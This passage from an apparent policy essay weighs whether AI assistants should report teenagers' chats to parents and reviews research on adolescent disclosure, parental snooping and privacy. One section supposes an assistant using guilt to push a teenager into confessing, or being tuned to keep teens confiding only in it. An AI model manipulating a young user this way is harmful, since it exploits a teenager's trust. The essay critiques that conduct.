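Supporters can answer by adding a danger alert as a backstop, as the design by Wen, Liu and Yao does. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 teenagers are in serious danger and the software recognises 60% of such cases. Alerts alone would reach 60 parents. If 30 of the teenagers tell a parent with the assistant's help, and the software recognises 60% of the other 70 cases, 72 parents find out. But the 70 who don't tell a parent may also write more guardedly. If the software recognises only 30% of their cases, 51 parents find out, compared with 39 with alerts alone. Assisted telling informs more parents in both cases, but in the second, 49 still don't find out.

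The alerts to parents that serve as a backstop also have to work. In October 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts explicitly on accounts linked to a parent and received no alerts.

### Consent under pressure

A teenager may not agree freely. The parent usually pays for the phone and can take it away. Once parents know that the assistant can write a summary, some will ask for one every Sunday, and a teenager who refuses will seem to have something to hide. A feature meant to give the teenager a choice would then work much like a weekly report. The notice that Character.AI sends when a teenager disconnects can create the same pressure, because the teenager has to explain it.

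Design can reduce the pressure. The assistant needn't show parents whether a draft exists, and it can delete drafts that the teenager doesn't send. It can also ask the teenager privately whether sending the message was their own idea. None of this stops a parent who stands over the teenager and demands to see the screen. Still, a teenager who writes a summary under pressure can leave out the question about the pill, whereas a parent with the transcripts would see it.

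### When encouragement becomes manipulation

An assistant that has talked with a teenager every night for a year has a good record of what sways them. It could get them to confess by writing that their mother would be heartbroken to find out some other way. Family researchers call it psychological control when a parent applies pressure through guilt or the withdrawal of love, and it would be no better coming from a program. The company might train the assistant to apply this kind of pressure if it judged the feature by how many teenagers told their parents. A company that wanted teenagers to keep chatting would instead be tempted to let them confide only in the assistant.

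A reasonable test is whether the encouragement would still work if the teenager could see what the assistant was doing and why. Telling them that the driver will probably be drunk passes this test because it is true and relevant. The assistant should also admit the reasons against telling a parent, as it did when it conceded that the mother might say no, and it should accept a refusal. If the assistant will send the parents a safety alert tomorrow whatever the teenager decides, it should say so and not present the conversation at home as optional.

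Even when an assistant helps honestly, it can help so much that a mother who receives a few polished sentences about her child's feelings wonders who wrote them. The assistant can avoid this by asking questions and keeping the teenager's own wording, even when the result is clumsy. Wen, Liu and Yao raise a related concern that teenagers may mistake an AI therapist's replies for real understanding and put off seeking help. Practicing a difficult conversation with an assistant is useful only if the teenager eventually has that conversation with a person.

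### Where the three views disagree about the facts

People who favour visibility, confidentiality or assisted telling partly disagree about values, such as how much a 15-year-old's privacy matters. But each view also relies on claims about families and software that research can test. Four questions matter most:

1. Where does parents' knowledge of their teenagers come from? If parents learn mostly by asking and checking, an assistant's reports would extend something that already works. If they learn mostly because teenagers tell them, protecting that habit matters more than any report.
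2. Does monitoring make teenagers tell their parents less? If it does, a parent who reads transcripts could end up knowing less overall. If it doesn't, the case for visibility is much stronger.
3. Do teenagers hold back when they expect someone to report what they say? If many do, transcripts would lose much of their value, and even a danger alert could keep some teenagers from mentioning danger.
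4. Can an assistant recognise when a teenager is in danger? Conditional confidentiality depends on this almost entirely, and assisted telling depends on it for every teenager who decides not to tell.

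## Where parents' knowledge of their teenagers comes from

Psychologists used to advise parents to keep close track of their teenagers, because many studies had found that well-monitored teenagers got into less trouble. In 2000, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr, two psychologists in Sweden, showed that the researchers in most of those studies had asked only how much parents knew about their teenagers' lives, and had assumed that parents found it out by checking. Stattin and Kerr found that parents knew these things mainly because their teenagers told them.

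### What the earlier studies measured

Researchers defined monitoring as something parents do: paying attention to where a child goes, with whom and what for, so that they can punish misbehaviour or keep the child away from bad company. The idea spread widely, according to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall's *A Historical Overview of the Field*. The World Health Organization included monitoring in its assessments of child development, and in one television advertisement parents explained how they knew their child didn't smoke: "I ask!"

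However, most researchers measured monitoring by asking teenagers how much their parents "REALLY know" about their activities and whereabouts. A father who searches his son's room can get the same score on that question as a father whose son chats to him over dinner. Racz and McMahon (2011) likewise concluded that earlier research had largely measured parents' knowledge rather than how parents got it.

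Some of the earliest work was more careful. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2006), in *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior*, point out that in the 1980s Gerald Patterson and colleagues used several measures and informants, and found that monitoring was the strongest predictor of delinquency and contact with the police. So the evidence for monitoring never came entirely from badly worded questions, although most later studies relied on them.

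### Telling, asking and household rules

For *Parental Monitoring*, Stattin and Kerr (2000) surveyed 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. Kerr and Stattin published a companion study of 1,186 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents the same year. They measured parents' knowledge separately from three possible sources of it: disclosure, solicitation and control. *Evidence of Factorial Validity of Parental Knowledge, Control and Solicitation* (Lionetti, Keijsers and colleagues, 2016) lists the questions, which people answer on a five-point scale from "never" to "always".

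| Scale | Questions | What they ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Parental knowledge | 9 | Whether parents know what the teenager does in their free time, what they spend money on, and where they go at night |
| Disclosure | 5 | Whether the teenager talks about friends unprompted, likes to tell parents about their evenings, and keeps few secrets |
| Solicitation | 5 | How often parents ask about school or free time, and how often they talk to the teenager's friends |
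| Control | 6 | Whether the teenager needs permission to go out on a weeknight, and must say beforehand where they are going on a Saturday and with whom |

In the study of 703 families, parents' knowledge came mainly from teenagers' disclosure. Disclosure was also most closely linked to delinquency, which Stattin and Kerr measured both broadly, as norm-breaking, and narrowly, as contact with the police. The pattern was the same in teenagers' and parents' answers, for boys and girls, and for teenagers with and without behaviour problems. According to Soenens and colleagues, the companion study found that disclosure also predicted teenagers' general adjustment better than solicitation or control did.

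Stattin and Kerr concluded that tracking and surveillance were not the best advice to give parents. They thought better advice would have to start with what makes teenagers willing to tell their parents things.

The five questions may not justify the word "disclosure". Tilton-Weaver and Marshall object that only one of them measured whether teenagers told their parents things willingly, so a teenager who answers a parent's questions at dinner every night might also score highly. This may be a little harsh, since the version Lionetti and colleagues list asks whether teenagers tell parents about friends "spontaneously", want to talk about school, and like to describe their evenings. But two of the five questions are about keeping secrets, which is different from saying little. When Lionetti and colleagues tested the scale, it worked properly only after they separated secrecy from disclosure.

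### How strong the links are

Lionetti and colleagues gave the questions to 1,071 Italian teenagers aged 13 to 18. Disclosure contributed the most to parents' knowledge. Control and a lack of secrecy contributed less, and solicitation had no significant link to knowledge once the researchers accounted for the other three.

Soenens and colleagues found similar links between teenagers' disclosure and parents' knowledge in a study of 690 Belgian secondary school students, with an average age of 17, and more than 500 of their mothers and 500 of their fathers. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.62 for both parents in the teenagers' answers, and 0.46 for mothers and 0.52 for fathers in the parents' own answers. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so disclosure accounted for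 about 38% of the variation in knowledge in the teenagers' answers and 21% in the mothers'.

Parents who hear a lot from their teenagers also tend to be warm towards them, so Soenens and colleagues estimated how strongly each factor was associated with parents' knowledge, with the others held constant. The figures below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary. For example, the 0.45 means that when two teenagers are otherwise similar but one scores a standard deviation higher on disclosure, that teenager's mother tends to score 0.45 standard deviations higher on knowledge.

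| Link with the parent's knowledge | Mothers, as teenagers see it | Mothers, as they see it | Fathers, as teenagers see it | Fathers, as they see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Behavioural control | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Warmth | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

In the teenagers' answers, disclosure clearly has the strongest link to parents' knowledge. In the parents' answers, its link is about as strong as that of warmth and only slightly stronger than that of control. These figures don't contradict Stattin and Kerr, because warmth isn't itself a source of information. Soenens and colleagues also defined control more broadly, as clear expectations combined with efforts to find out where the teenager goes and with whom. Even so, the figures suggest that parents learn a fair amount in ways other than being told.

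### Following teenagers over time

A survey taken at one moment can't show whether teenagers told their parents things before their parents knew them. Kerr, Stattin and Burk (2010), in *A Reinterpretation of Parental Monitoring in Longitudinal Perspective*, studied the question again using data collected over time. Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, say the result replicated and extended the original findings. The Swedish team also spent five years following young people aged 10 to 18 and their parents in one municipality. According to the project's final report, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Bortom föräldraskap*, the team wanted to challenge the assumption that parents' behaviour shapes teenagers' behaviour and is unaffected by it.

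In *Reciprocal effects between parental solicitation, parental control, adolescent disclosure, and adolescent delinquency*, Keijsers, Branje and colleagues (2010) surveyed 289 teenagers, most of them about 14, and both their parents, on two occasions. Teenagers who disclosed more at the start were less delinquent later, and those who were more delinquent at the start disclosed less later. Neither parental solicitation nor parental control predicted later delinquency. The results held after the researchers accounted for how much free time the teenagers spent with their parents and with friends.

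*A Longitudinal Examination of the Bidirectional Associations Among Perceived Parenting Behaviors* (2011) describes a similar loop between parents' knowledge and problem behaviour in a much larger group of 2,941 students, surveyed every year from grade 9 to grade 12. If trouble makes a teenager talk less, parents lose their main source of information when they most need it.

Parents' knowledge also tends to decline as teenagers grow up. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, a meta-analysis by Lionetti, Keijsers and others, combines 31 papers that followed teenagers for three months to seven years. The table shows the average change from the start of a study to the end, measured as Cohen's *d*, a standardised difference between two averages. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.5 a medium one.

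| Measure | Average change (*d*) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.40 | 17 |
| Parental knowledge | −0.25 | 9 |
| Solicitation, according to parents | −0.24 | 9 |
| Solicitation, according to teenagers | +0.04 | 8 |
| Disclosure | −0.15 | 15 |
| Secrecy | +0.19 | 6 |

Over time, parents relax their rules more than teenagers cut back on what they tell their parents. In studies longer than two years, parental control fell by 0.58. Parents also think they ask fewer questions, but teenagers don't notice any change, perhaps because the same question feels more intrusive at 16 than at 12.

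The results behind these averages varied widely between studies, and almost all the participants lived in Western countries. The averages also don't show why parents' knowledge falls. Less disclosure, more secrecy, looser rules and the extra time older teenagers spend away from home could all contribute.

### Do well-behaved teenagers just have less to hide?

An obvious alternative explanation for Stattin and Kerr's results is that bad behaviour gives teenagers a reason to tell their parents less. A teenager who spent Saturday evening drinking, for example, has more reason to keep quiet about it than one who went to the cinema. Disclosure would then be associated with good behaviour without causing it.

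Suppose that 20 out of 100 teenagers drank on Saturday. On Sunday, 75 of the 80 who didn't drink told their parents about their evening, but only five of the 20 drinkers did. About 6% of the 80 who told their parents had been drinking, compared with 75% of the 20 who said nothing. The conversations came after the drinking, so they couldn't have prevented it, but a researcher who saw only those two percentages might conclude that talking to parents protects teenagers from alcohol.

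Researchers have some evidence against this explanation. Stattin and Kerr found the same pattern among teenagers with and without behaviour problems. Keijsers and colleagues found that disclosure predicted later delinquency, which would be surprising if disclosure were only a result of earlier good behaviour. Soenens and colleagues tested a version of their model in which problem behaviour came first and reduced disclosure and knowledge, but this version fitted their data poorly.

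None of this rules out the explanation. Keijsers and colleagues also found that delinquency reduces disclosure, as the explanation predicts. A cautious, conscientious teenager might tell their parents more and also drink less for years, so following teenagers over time would not show whether disclosure or temperament accounts for the lower drinking. A single survey like the Belgian one can show which model fits better, but not which event happened first. Most likely, disclosure does some good and also reflects how much a teenager has to hide.

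### What parents can still do

Some psychologists worried that Stattin and Kerr's readers would conclude that parents hardly matter. Anne Fletcher, Laurence Steinberg and Meeshay Williams-Wheeler argued in 2004 that parents do matter, using data from 3,998 American high school students and a follow-up a year later. They found that parents who were warm, actively sought information and controlled things like spending and dating knew more about their teenagers. Control was also weakly linked to substance use and delinquency in ways that parents' knowledge didn't explain. They concluded that monitoring and control strongly predict whether teenagers have the chance and the wish to behave as their parents would like.

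Aks and colleagues report mixed results from this study. Active monitoring was associated with greater knowledge (a coefficient of 0.31 in the full sample), and greater knowledge was associated with less substance use (−0.28). But knowledge only weakly predicted substance use a year later (−0.08). Among parents with the same level of knowledge, those who monitored more had teenagers who used slightly more drugs and alcohol. Monitoring may have increased substance use, but it is at least as likely that parents ask more questions when they suspect it.

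The study also left out the most important comparison because, as Soenens and colleagues point out, Fletcher's team never measured disclosure. The team assumed that warm, attentive parents know more because their children tell them more, which is close to Stattin and Kerr's view.

Soenens and colleagues tested that assumption in their Belgian families and found good support for it. Warmth had by far the strongest link to disclosure, with coefficients of 0.41 to 0.55 depending on the parent and on who answered. Their measure of warmth included whether a parent makes the teenager feel better after the teenager has talked about their worries. Behavioural control had a small positive link to disclosure, of 0.10 to 0.13. Psychological control, the use of guilt and similar pressure, was linked to less disclosure, at −0.14 to −0.23. Parents may therefore influence what they know a good deal, mostly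 through how they treat a teenager who talks to them. But it is also easier to be warm towards teenagers who talk openly, and Soenens and colleagues think the influence probably runs both ways.

Firm supervision may matter more for some families than others. The Belgian sample was white, mostly middle-class and mostly living with both parents. Soenens and colleagues cite Walker-Barnes and Mason (2001), who found that behavioural control protected Black teenagers in poorer and more dangerous neighbourhoods more than it protected white teenagers. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a study by Robert Laird and colleagues in which mothers' questions were associated with a fall in delinquency among young American teenagers who had a lot of unsupervised time, or who doubted their parents' right to know.

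Aks and colleagues accept that most of what parents know comes from disclosure, but object that monitoring can change behaviour even if the parent learns nothing. For example, a teenager whose phone shares its location may stay away from a party because a parent could look, even though the parent never opens the app. They found only three published studies that tested how much of monitoring's effect depends on the parent's knowledge. Where they could calculate that share, it was between 6% and 34%.

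Those percentages come from five results in two of the studies, and the path through parents' knowledge wasn't statistically significant in three of the five. The argument is still sensible, and it applies directly to transcript access. A 15-year-old who knows their mother can read the chats might behave differently on Saturday, or might go to the party anyway and ask a different chatbot about alcohol.

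### What parents think they know

Parents tend to rate their knowledge of their teenagers higher than the teenagers do. On the five-point scale that Soenens and colleagues used, mothers rated their own knowledge 4.42 on average, while teenagers rated it 4.15. Fathers rated theirs 4.07, while teenagers rated it 3.69. The gap was wider for how much teenagers disclosed, which mothers rated 4.09 and teenagers 3.63. Not every parent took part, so the parents' and teenagers' averages cover slightly different sets of families.

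Olsson, Kalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, found the same tendency in a study of 1,885 Swedish teenagers followed from the age of 12 or 13. Disclosure was again the strongest predictor of parents' knowledge, and parents often overestimated what they knew and how well their children communicated with them. Kapetanovic and Boson (2020), in *Discrepancies in parents' and adolescents' reports on parent-adolescent communication*, found that teenagers whose parents overestimated communication had poorer psychological health. A parent's false confidence could leave a teenager without help, but the link could also arise because a depressed teenager withdraws before the parent notices.

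In the example of Saturday's party, the 15-year-old's parents believe that their child will be at a friend's house. If a researcher asked them how often they know where their child goes at night, they would honestly answer "always". The question measures how much parents believe they know, and nobody checks whether they are right. Teenagers' answers about what their parents know are no more reliable, because teenagers may not realise that their parents have heard something from a teacher or neighbour.

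Relying on one person's answers can also make a link look stronger than it is. Soenens and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between teenagers' delinquency and their disclosure to their mothers when the teenagers rated both, but −0.17 when the mothers rated disclosure and the teenagers rated delinquency. A teenager who wants to look good may overstate their disclosure and understate their delinquency, and one in a bad mood may do the reverse. Mothers may also be poor judges of disclosure, so the true figure could lie between the two.

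Researchers also hear from some families more than others. In the Swedish cohort, only 32% of parents answered the first questionnaire and 41% the second, and separated parents answered less often. Families in which parents and teenagers barely speak are probably among the hardest to recruit.

### Why "mostly from disclosure" is not a percentage

The studies compared families to find which differences between them went with differences in parents' knowledge. None of them counted the facts parents learned by being told, so the results don't show that parents learn, say, 60% of what they know that way.

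A weak link between solicitation and knowledge shows that parents who ask more don't know much more than parents who ask less. It doesn't prove that asking is useless. If every parent in a town asked "How was school?" each afternoon, they might all learn a lot, but solicitation would have no correlation with knowledge because it would not vary between families.

Comparing families may also fail to predict what happens when one family changes. Families in which teenagers talk freely may differ from others in income, temperament and many other ways. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* notes that many studies that follow people over time still mix differences between families with changes within them. A parent deciding whether to switch on topic summaries needs to know how doing so would change their own family, including whether monitoring would make their teenager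 tell them less.

### What this means for a reporting rule

The research gives an assistant's maker good reason to protect teenagers' willingness to tell their parents things. Suppose a mother learns ten things about her son's life in a typical month, seven of them because he tells her, and a topic summary would add two more. If the summary annoys him so much that he stops telling her about three of the seven, she ends up knowing nine things instead of ten. She also loses more useful information, since a son who describes a fight with a friend usually explains what it was about, while a topic summary might list only "relationships".

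In these studies, parents who knew a lot usually had teenagers who talked to them. This also undermines a common argument for reports, which is that teenagers whose parents know more get into less trouble, so giving parents more information should keep teenagers safer. A company that emails a parent the same facts provides the knowledge without the conversation, and nobody has shown that this has the same benefit. The parent might use the information well, for example by arranging a lift home from a party, but the link between knowledge and good behaviour is not evidence that they will.

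Arguments about chatbots usually give household rules too little attention. In both the Italian and the Belgian studies, parental control was independently linked to parents' knowledge. A parent who wants to know about Saturday can require the teenager to say where they are going and who will be there, without needing a report from an assistant. The teenager can lie, as the 15-year-old in the example is already doing.

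Most parents know less about their child at 16 than they did at 12, and they have usually loosened the rules themselves. A drop in what a teenager shares is therefore poor evidence of danger, and a product that reported as much about a 17-year-old as about a 13-year-old wouldn't match how most families behave. This doesn't prove that the change is good for teenagers.

Stattin and Kerr's findings don't show that transcripts would tell parents little. Asking works only if the teenager or a friend answers honestly, whereas a transcript contains what the teenager has already written, whether or not they would have told their parent. The parents in these studies had no such transcripts, so the weak results for asking can't predict how much they would have learned from them. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe research in the United States, Chile and the Philippines in which parents knew what teenagers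 revealed and didn't know what they concealed. That finding supports caution about damaging trust, but it is also the best argument for a report that doesn't depend on the teenager's willingness to speak.

The questions cover friends, school, money and evenings out, which are only part of what teenagers discuss with an assistant. They leave out whether parents know that their child is worried about their body, wants to understand the contraceptive pill or has thought about self-harm. Disclosure might be the main way parents hear about a party and still be a poor way for them to hear about suicidal thoughts. McBain and colleagues found that most young people who ask a chatbot about their mental health tell nobody, so there would often be no disclosure for a danger alert to replace.

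## Whether monitoring makes teenagers tell their parents less

When a parent starts reading a teenager's chats, the teenager may tell them less. Critics of monitoring think this is likely, because teenagers who feel watched stop volunteering things. How well the evidence supports them depends on the kind of monitoring. Parents who ask questions don't seem to hear less as a result, and may hear more. Parents whose teenagers see them as nosy, cold or manipulative tend to hear less, but the effects are small, and it isn't always clear whether the teenagers saw them that way before they started sharing less.

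### How snooping could leave a parent knowing less

A worried parent might look through a teenager's phone because, unlike asking questions or setting household rules, it doesn't need the teenager's cooperation. Hawk, Becht and Branje (2015), in *“Snooping” as a Distinct Parental Monitoring Strategy*, ran three studies of parents and teenagers. They found that snooping differed from asking and rule-setting in how often parents did it, how closely it was tied to a sense of invaded privacy, and how it was linked to poor communication, problem behaviour and strained relationships.

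*Within-family dyadic patterns of parental monitoring and adolescent information management* (2018) sorted 174 families by how the parents gathered information and how the teenagers, aged almost 16 on average, managed it. Mother-teenager pairs fell into three groups (open, intrusive and indirect), and father-teenager pairs into two (reserved and covert). The groups differed most in how much parents snooped and how much teenagers told them voluntarily. The study shows which behaviours occur together but not which came first, so a mother may snoop because her son has already gone quiet.

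In *I still haven't found what I'm looking for*, Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2013) followed 497 Dutch teenagers, aged 13 at the start, and both their parents for three years to try to establish the order of events. When teenagers felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents reported knowing less about them a year later. The researchers traced this link through secrecy for mothers, but not for fathers. Teenagers who felt intruded on kept more secrets, and their mothers noticed the secrecy and reported knowing less.

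Skyler Hawk, who led the study, told Nautilus' *Parents Shouldn't Spy on Their Kids* that highly intrusive behaviour "is ultimately going to backfire" on parents. The researchers measured whether teenagers felt that their privacy was respected, not whether anyone had searched their rooms, although the article calls the parents snoops. A teenager can feel that a parent is invading their privacy just by asking too many questions.

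The proposed chain starts with the teenager's feelings, so a parent whom the teenager never suspects could keep snooping without triggering it. But that parent can't easily use what they learn, because a sudden question about Saturday's party would give them away. The parent may also get caught eventually. If the teenager has a 5% chance of finding out each month, the chance of finding out within two years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

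### Changes inside one family

The Dutch study compared teenagers with one another, so it can't show what would happen if one mother became more intrusive. That would be a within-family effect, in which one change in a family precedes another in the same family. Such an effect can run in the opposite direction from the differences between families. In this invented example, two teenagers rate from 1 to 5 how many secrets they keep and how nosy their parents seem.

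| Teenager | Secrets in October | Nosiness in October | Secrets in January | Nosiness in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Ben keeps more secrets than Anna and has nosier parents, so secrecy and nosiness seem to go together. But in January, both teenagers kept more secrets and found their parents less nosy. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

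Researchers can separate the two patterns by splitting each answer into three parts:

x = m + f + d

In this equation, m is the average answer in that survey, f is the teenager's lasting difference from the average, and d is how far the teenager is from their own usual level at the time. The model then uses only the d values to test whether, for example, more parental prying than usual in autumn is followed by more secrecy than usual in winter. Because f captures lasting differences between families, such as a teenager's temperament, these no longer distort the result, although something new, such as a boyfriend who appears between surveys, still can.

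*Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy* (Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2018) used this method with 244 teenagers at a Dutch school, who were almost 14 on average. They answered three questionnaires, three months apart, which asked whether their parents were always nosing into their business, had to know everything about them and butted into private matters.

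Dietvorst and colleagues got much the same result as the 2013 study when they used the older method. Teenagers who felt their privacy was more invaded were more secretive three months later, but the effect was small, with a coefficient of 0.11. A teenager who scored one standard deviation higher on feeling invaded would later score about 0.07 of a point higher on a five-point scale of secrecy.

The new method produced a different result. Teenagers who generally found their parents more intrusive also generally kept more secrets (a correlation of 0.65). But when a teenager kept more secrets than usual, they found their parents less intrusive three months later (−0.39 over the first interval and −0.27 over the second). Finding their parents more intrusive than usual didn't predict more secrecy. If anything, it predicted less, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

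Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that secrecy can help teenagers become more independent, because parents then intrude less, or at least seem to. This is plausible, but the sample was small, with only 183 teenagers answering each of the later questionnaires. A mother who had given up on her son and stopped asking him questions would also have seemed less intrusive.

Peng, Hawk and Wang (2023) found almost the opposite in *Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents*. They surveyed 289 Chinese teenagers of about the same age every six months for a year. When the teenagers felt that their parents were invading their privacy more than usual, they later told their parents less and kept more secrets. How much they told their parents or kept secret did not predict how invaded they felt afterwards.

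The Chinese study is the best support for critics of monitoring, because it tracks changes within families and measures how much teenagers tell their parents as well as how much they keep secret. Deference to parents probably doesn't explain why its results differ from the Dutch ones, since people usually expect Chinese teenagers to be more deferential. Peng and colleagues think that stereotype may be out of date. The longer gap between surveys could matter, since Dietvorst and colleagues warn that an effect can reverse over time.

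Both studies also estimate a single average effect for all families. An intrusive parent may drive a teenager into secrecy in some homes, while a secretive teenager may lead a parent to monitor less in others, and the average could hide both effects. It seems likely that feeling spied on makes some teenagers more guarded, but nobody can yet predict how much less a particular teenager would tell a parent who monitors them.

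### Asking questions and setting rules

Asking openly has a better record. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, by Sabina Kapetanovic, Savannah Boele and Therése Skoog, surveyed 1,515 Swedish teenagers three times, from an average age of 13 to almost 16. It used the same method as Dietvorst and colleagues to look for changes within families. Disclosure varied a lot within families, with 49% of the variation coming from teenagers telling their parents more or less than they usually did.

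The table shows what followed about a year after a family scored higher than usual on a measure. The two coefficients are for the first and second intervals.

| More than usual | What followed | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | More disclosure | 0.17, 0.16 |
| Disclosure | More solicitation | 0.13, 0.11 |
| Solicitation | Less control | −0.10, −0.09 |
| Control | No clear change in disclosure | 0.01, 0.01 |
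| Control | Less delinquency | −0.06, −0.06 |
| Disclosure | Less delinquency | −0.18, −0.16 |
| Delinquency | Less disclosure | −0.06, −0.10 |

Asking and telling therefore reinforced each other. A father who has heard about his teenager's quarrel with a friend can ask how things are with that friend, which sounds more like interest than "Where were you?" When parents asked more than usual, their rules were looser a year later, perhaps because they had heard enough to feel reassured.

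Stricter rules were followed by slightly less delinquency and didn't reduce how much teenagers told their parents. This is encouraging for parents who want to know where their teenager will be on Saturday. But the delinquency result depends on few teenagers, because most had done almost nothing wrong. The average delinquency score at the first survey was below 1.1 on a scale that starts at 1.

The benefit of asking was modest too. If a parent's questions increased by half a point on the three-point scale, the teenager's disclosure a year later would be about 0.07 of a point higher. Teenagers gave all the answers, which can make links look stronger than they are. A third of the teenagers had dropped out by the last survey, and those who stayed had told their parents more at the start.

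Earlier studies give less reason for confidence. Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog cite two that looked at changes within families. In both, teenagers told their mothers more at times when their mothers asked more. But in one of them, asking did not predict how much teenagers told their mothers later. In the other, teenagers told their mothers less at times when their mothers controlled them more, so rules may sometimes lead teenagers to tell their parents less.

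McCann, Perra and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing elements of a family approach to reduce adolescent drinking frequency*, studied drinking, a risk closer to that of the party. They followed 4,937 pupils in Northern Ireland from about age 11 to 16. Pupils whose parents exercised more control had lower odds of frequent drinking a year later (odds ratio 0.86). How much parents asked made no clear difference.

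Pupils who drank every week also later kept more secrets than those who didn't drink, and their parents later exercised less control. A parent who notices this secrecy and then starts searching the teenager's room could easily conclude that the search caused the secrecy, or that the secrecy caused the drinking. McCann and colleagues compared pupils with one another instead of looking at changes within families.

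### Guilt, coldness and feeling controlled

Parents often combine several kinds of monitoring, so researchers who study only one kind may attribute the effects of another to it. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* (Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) tested all three together. The researchers questioned 1,215 teenagers in Colombia, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States at ages 13, 15 and 16.

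Neither parents' asking nor their rule-setting predicted how much teenagers later disclosed, but psychological control did so indirectly. It was measured partly by whether parents "act cold and unfriendly" when the teenager does something they don't like. Teenagers who reported more psychological control at 13 were more likely at 15 to feel that their parents neglected them and tried to control everything they did. Those who felt overcontrolled at 15 disclosed less at 16.

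The indirect effect was statistically significant but tiny, at −0.010. A teenager one standard deviation higher on psychological control at 13 would score about a hundredth of a standard deviation lower on disclosure at 16 through this route. Answers to the overcontrol questions also weren't very consistent with one another, which makes the size of the effect hard to measure. The study is better evidence that manipulation doesn't help than that it makes communication collapse.

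Selçuk and colleagues got a different result for asking when they changed how they measured disclosure. Their scale, adapted from Stattin and Kerr's, included the two questions about secrets. When they kept only the three about telling, teenagers who were asked more at 13 told their parents more at 15 (0.11), and those who were asked more at 15 told them more at 16 (0.09). Rule-setting still made no difference.

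A teenager can respond to questions by talking more without revealing any secrets. Asked "How was Friday?", a 15-year-old might describe the film, the pizza and who fell asleep without mentioning the vodka. A scale that combines telling and secrecy could fail to show the extra talk.

Keeping secrets from parents may be a better sign of trouble than simply telling them less. In *What parents don't know and how it may affect their children*, Frijns, Keijsers and colleagues (2010) surveyed 309 teenagers four times and measured secrecy separately from disclosure. Only secrecy predicted later emotional problems. Asking questions may therefore get teenagers to talk more without revealing much about what worries parents most.

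Selçuk and colleagues compared teenagers with one another, while the Swedish study looked at changes within families. Both found that teenagers told their parents more after their parents asked more, which makes the result more believable. But Selçuk and colleagues note that most earlier studies that tracked parents' questions over time, including some in the United States, the Netherlands and Sweden, found no such link. The safest conclusion is that ordinary questions rarely make teenagers say less, and sometimes lead them to say more.

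### Which matters teenagers think are their parents' business

A teenager may tell a parent who is driving them home without complaint, but resent being asked who they are texting. The psychologist Judith Smetana attributes this difference to the subject of the question. In her work, teenagers mostly accept their parents' authority over moral matters (such as hitting a brother), conventional matters (such as table manners) and prudential matters (those concerning health and safety). They are much less willing to accept it over personal matters, such as clothes, friendships and what they write in a diary.

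Smetana and colleagues (2006) studied 276 American 9th and 12th graders and 249 of their parents. Both groups thought teenagers had the strongest duty to tell their parents about prudential matters, meaning those that affect the teenager's health or safety, and the weakest duty to tell them about personal matters. Parents thought the duty to tell was stronger than teenagers did.

Many matters belong to more than one category. Dating is personal, but the age of the person the teenager is dating can affect safety. In the example of the 15-year-old, the drive home from the party is clearly prudential, although who will be there is partly personal. A general question about the contraceptive pill is mostly personal to the teenager, but a parent may see it as a matter of health, morality or both. In an earlier paper on privacy, Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues noted that parents may not realise they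 are intruding, because they often assume the information belongs to them too.

How a parent asks also matters. *Parental Solicitation and Adolescents' Information Management* examined whether asking works differently when parents support a teenager's autonomy, such as by letting them make some of their own decisions. Selçuk and colleagues cite this Swiss research as evidence that asking gets more answers when teenagers don't find it intrusive. Asking is also different when a teenager can decline to answer without being punished.

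How teenagers experience an intrusion on their privacy may depend more on what is done than on who does it. In *Adolescents' perceptions of privacy violations by parents, siblings, and friends*, 158 teenagers, aged almost 17 on average, described four kinds of possible intrusion in different relationships. Their experiences varied more between the kinds of intrusion than between the relationships. A teenager who hates having their messages read may therefore hate it whether the reader is a parent, a sibling or a friend.

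### How much culture changes the picture

Some evidence suggests that teenagers in some countries may accept more oversight because they expect parents to have more authority. According to Selçuk and colleagues, Turkish teenagers in one study regarded their parents' questions and rules as highly legitimate. In Sweden and the Netherlands, by contrast, researchers have linked parents' questions or rules to teenagers feeling that their parents invade their privacy and control them too much. Another study found that clear rules were associated with teenagers telling their parents less in the United States and the Philippines, but not in Chile.

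These differences don't follow a simple division between individualistic countries, which put more weight on personal independence, and collectivistic countries, which put more weight on family loyalty. Selçuk and colleagues expected asking and rules to work better in Colombia, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand than in Italy, Sweden and the United States, but found no significant difference between the two groups in how parents' behaviour was related to later disclosure.

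*Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems* (Kapetanovic, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,087 teenagers from 12 cultural groups in nine countries, who were questioned at 13 and again at 15. Black and Latino teenagers in the United States whose parents asked more questions at 13 tended to tell them more at 15 (coefficients of 0.25 and 0.31). Black American and Colombian teenagers whose parents were more controlling at 13 tended to tell them less at 15 (−0.25 and −0.22). In the other groups, neither asking nor control had a clear effect on how much teenagers told their parents.

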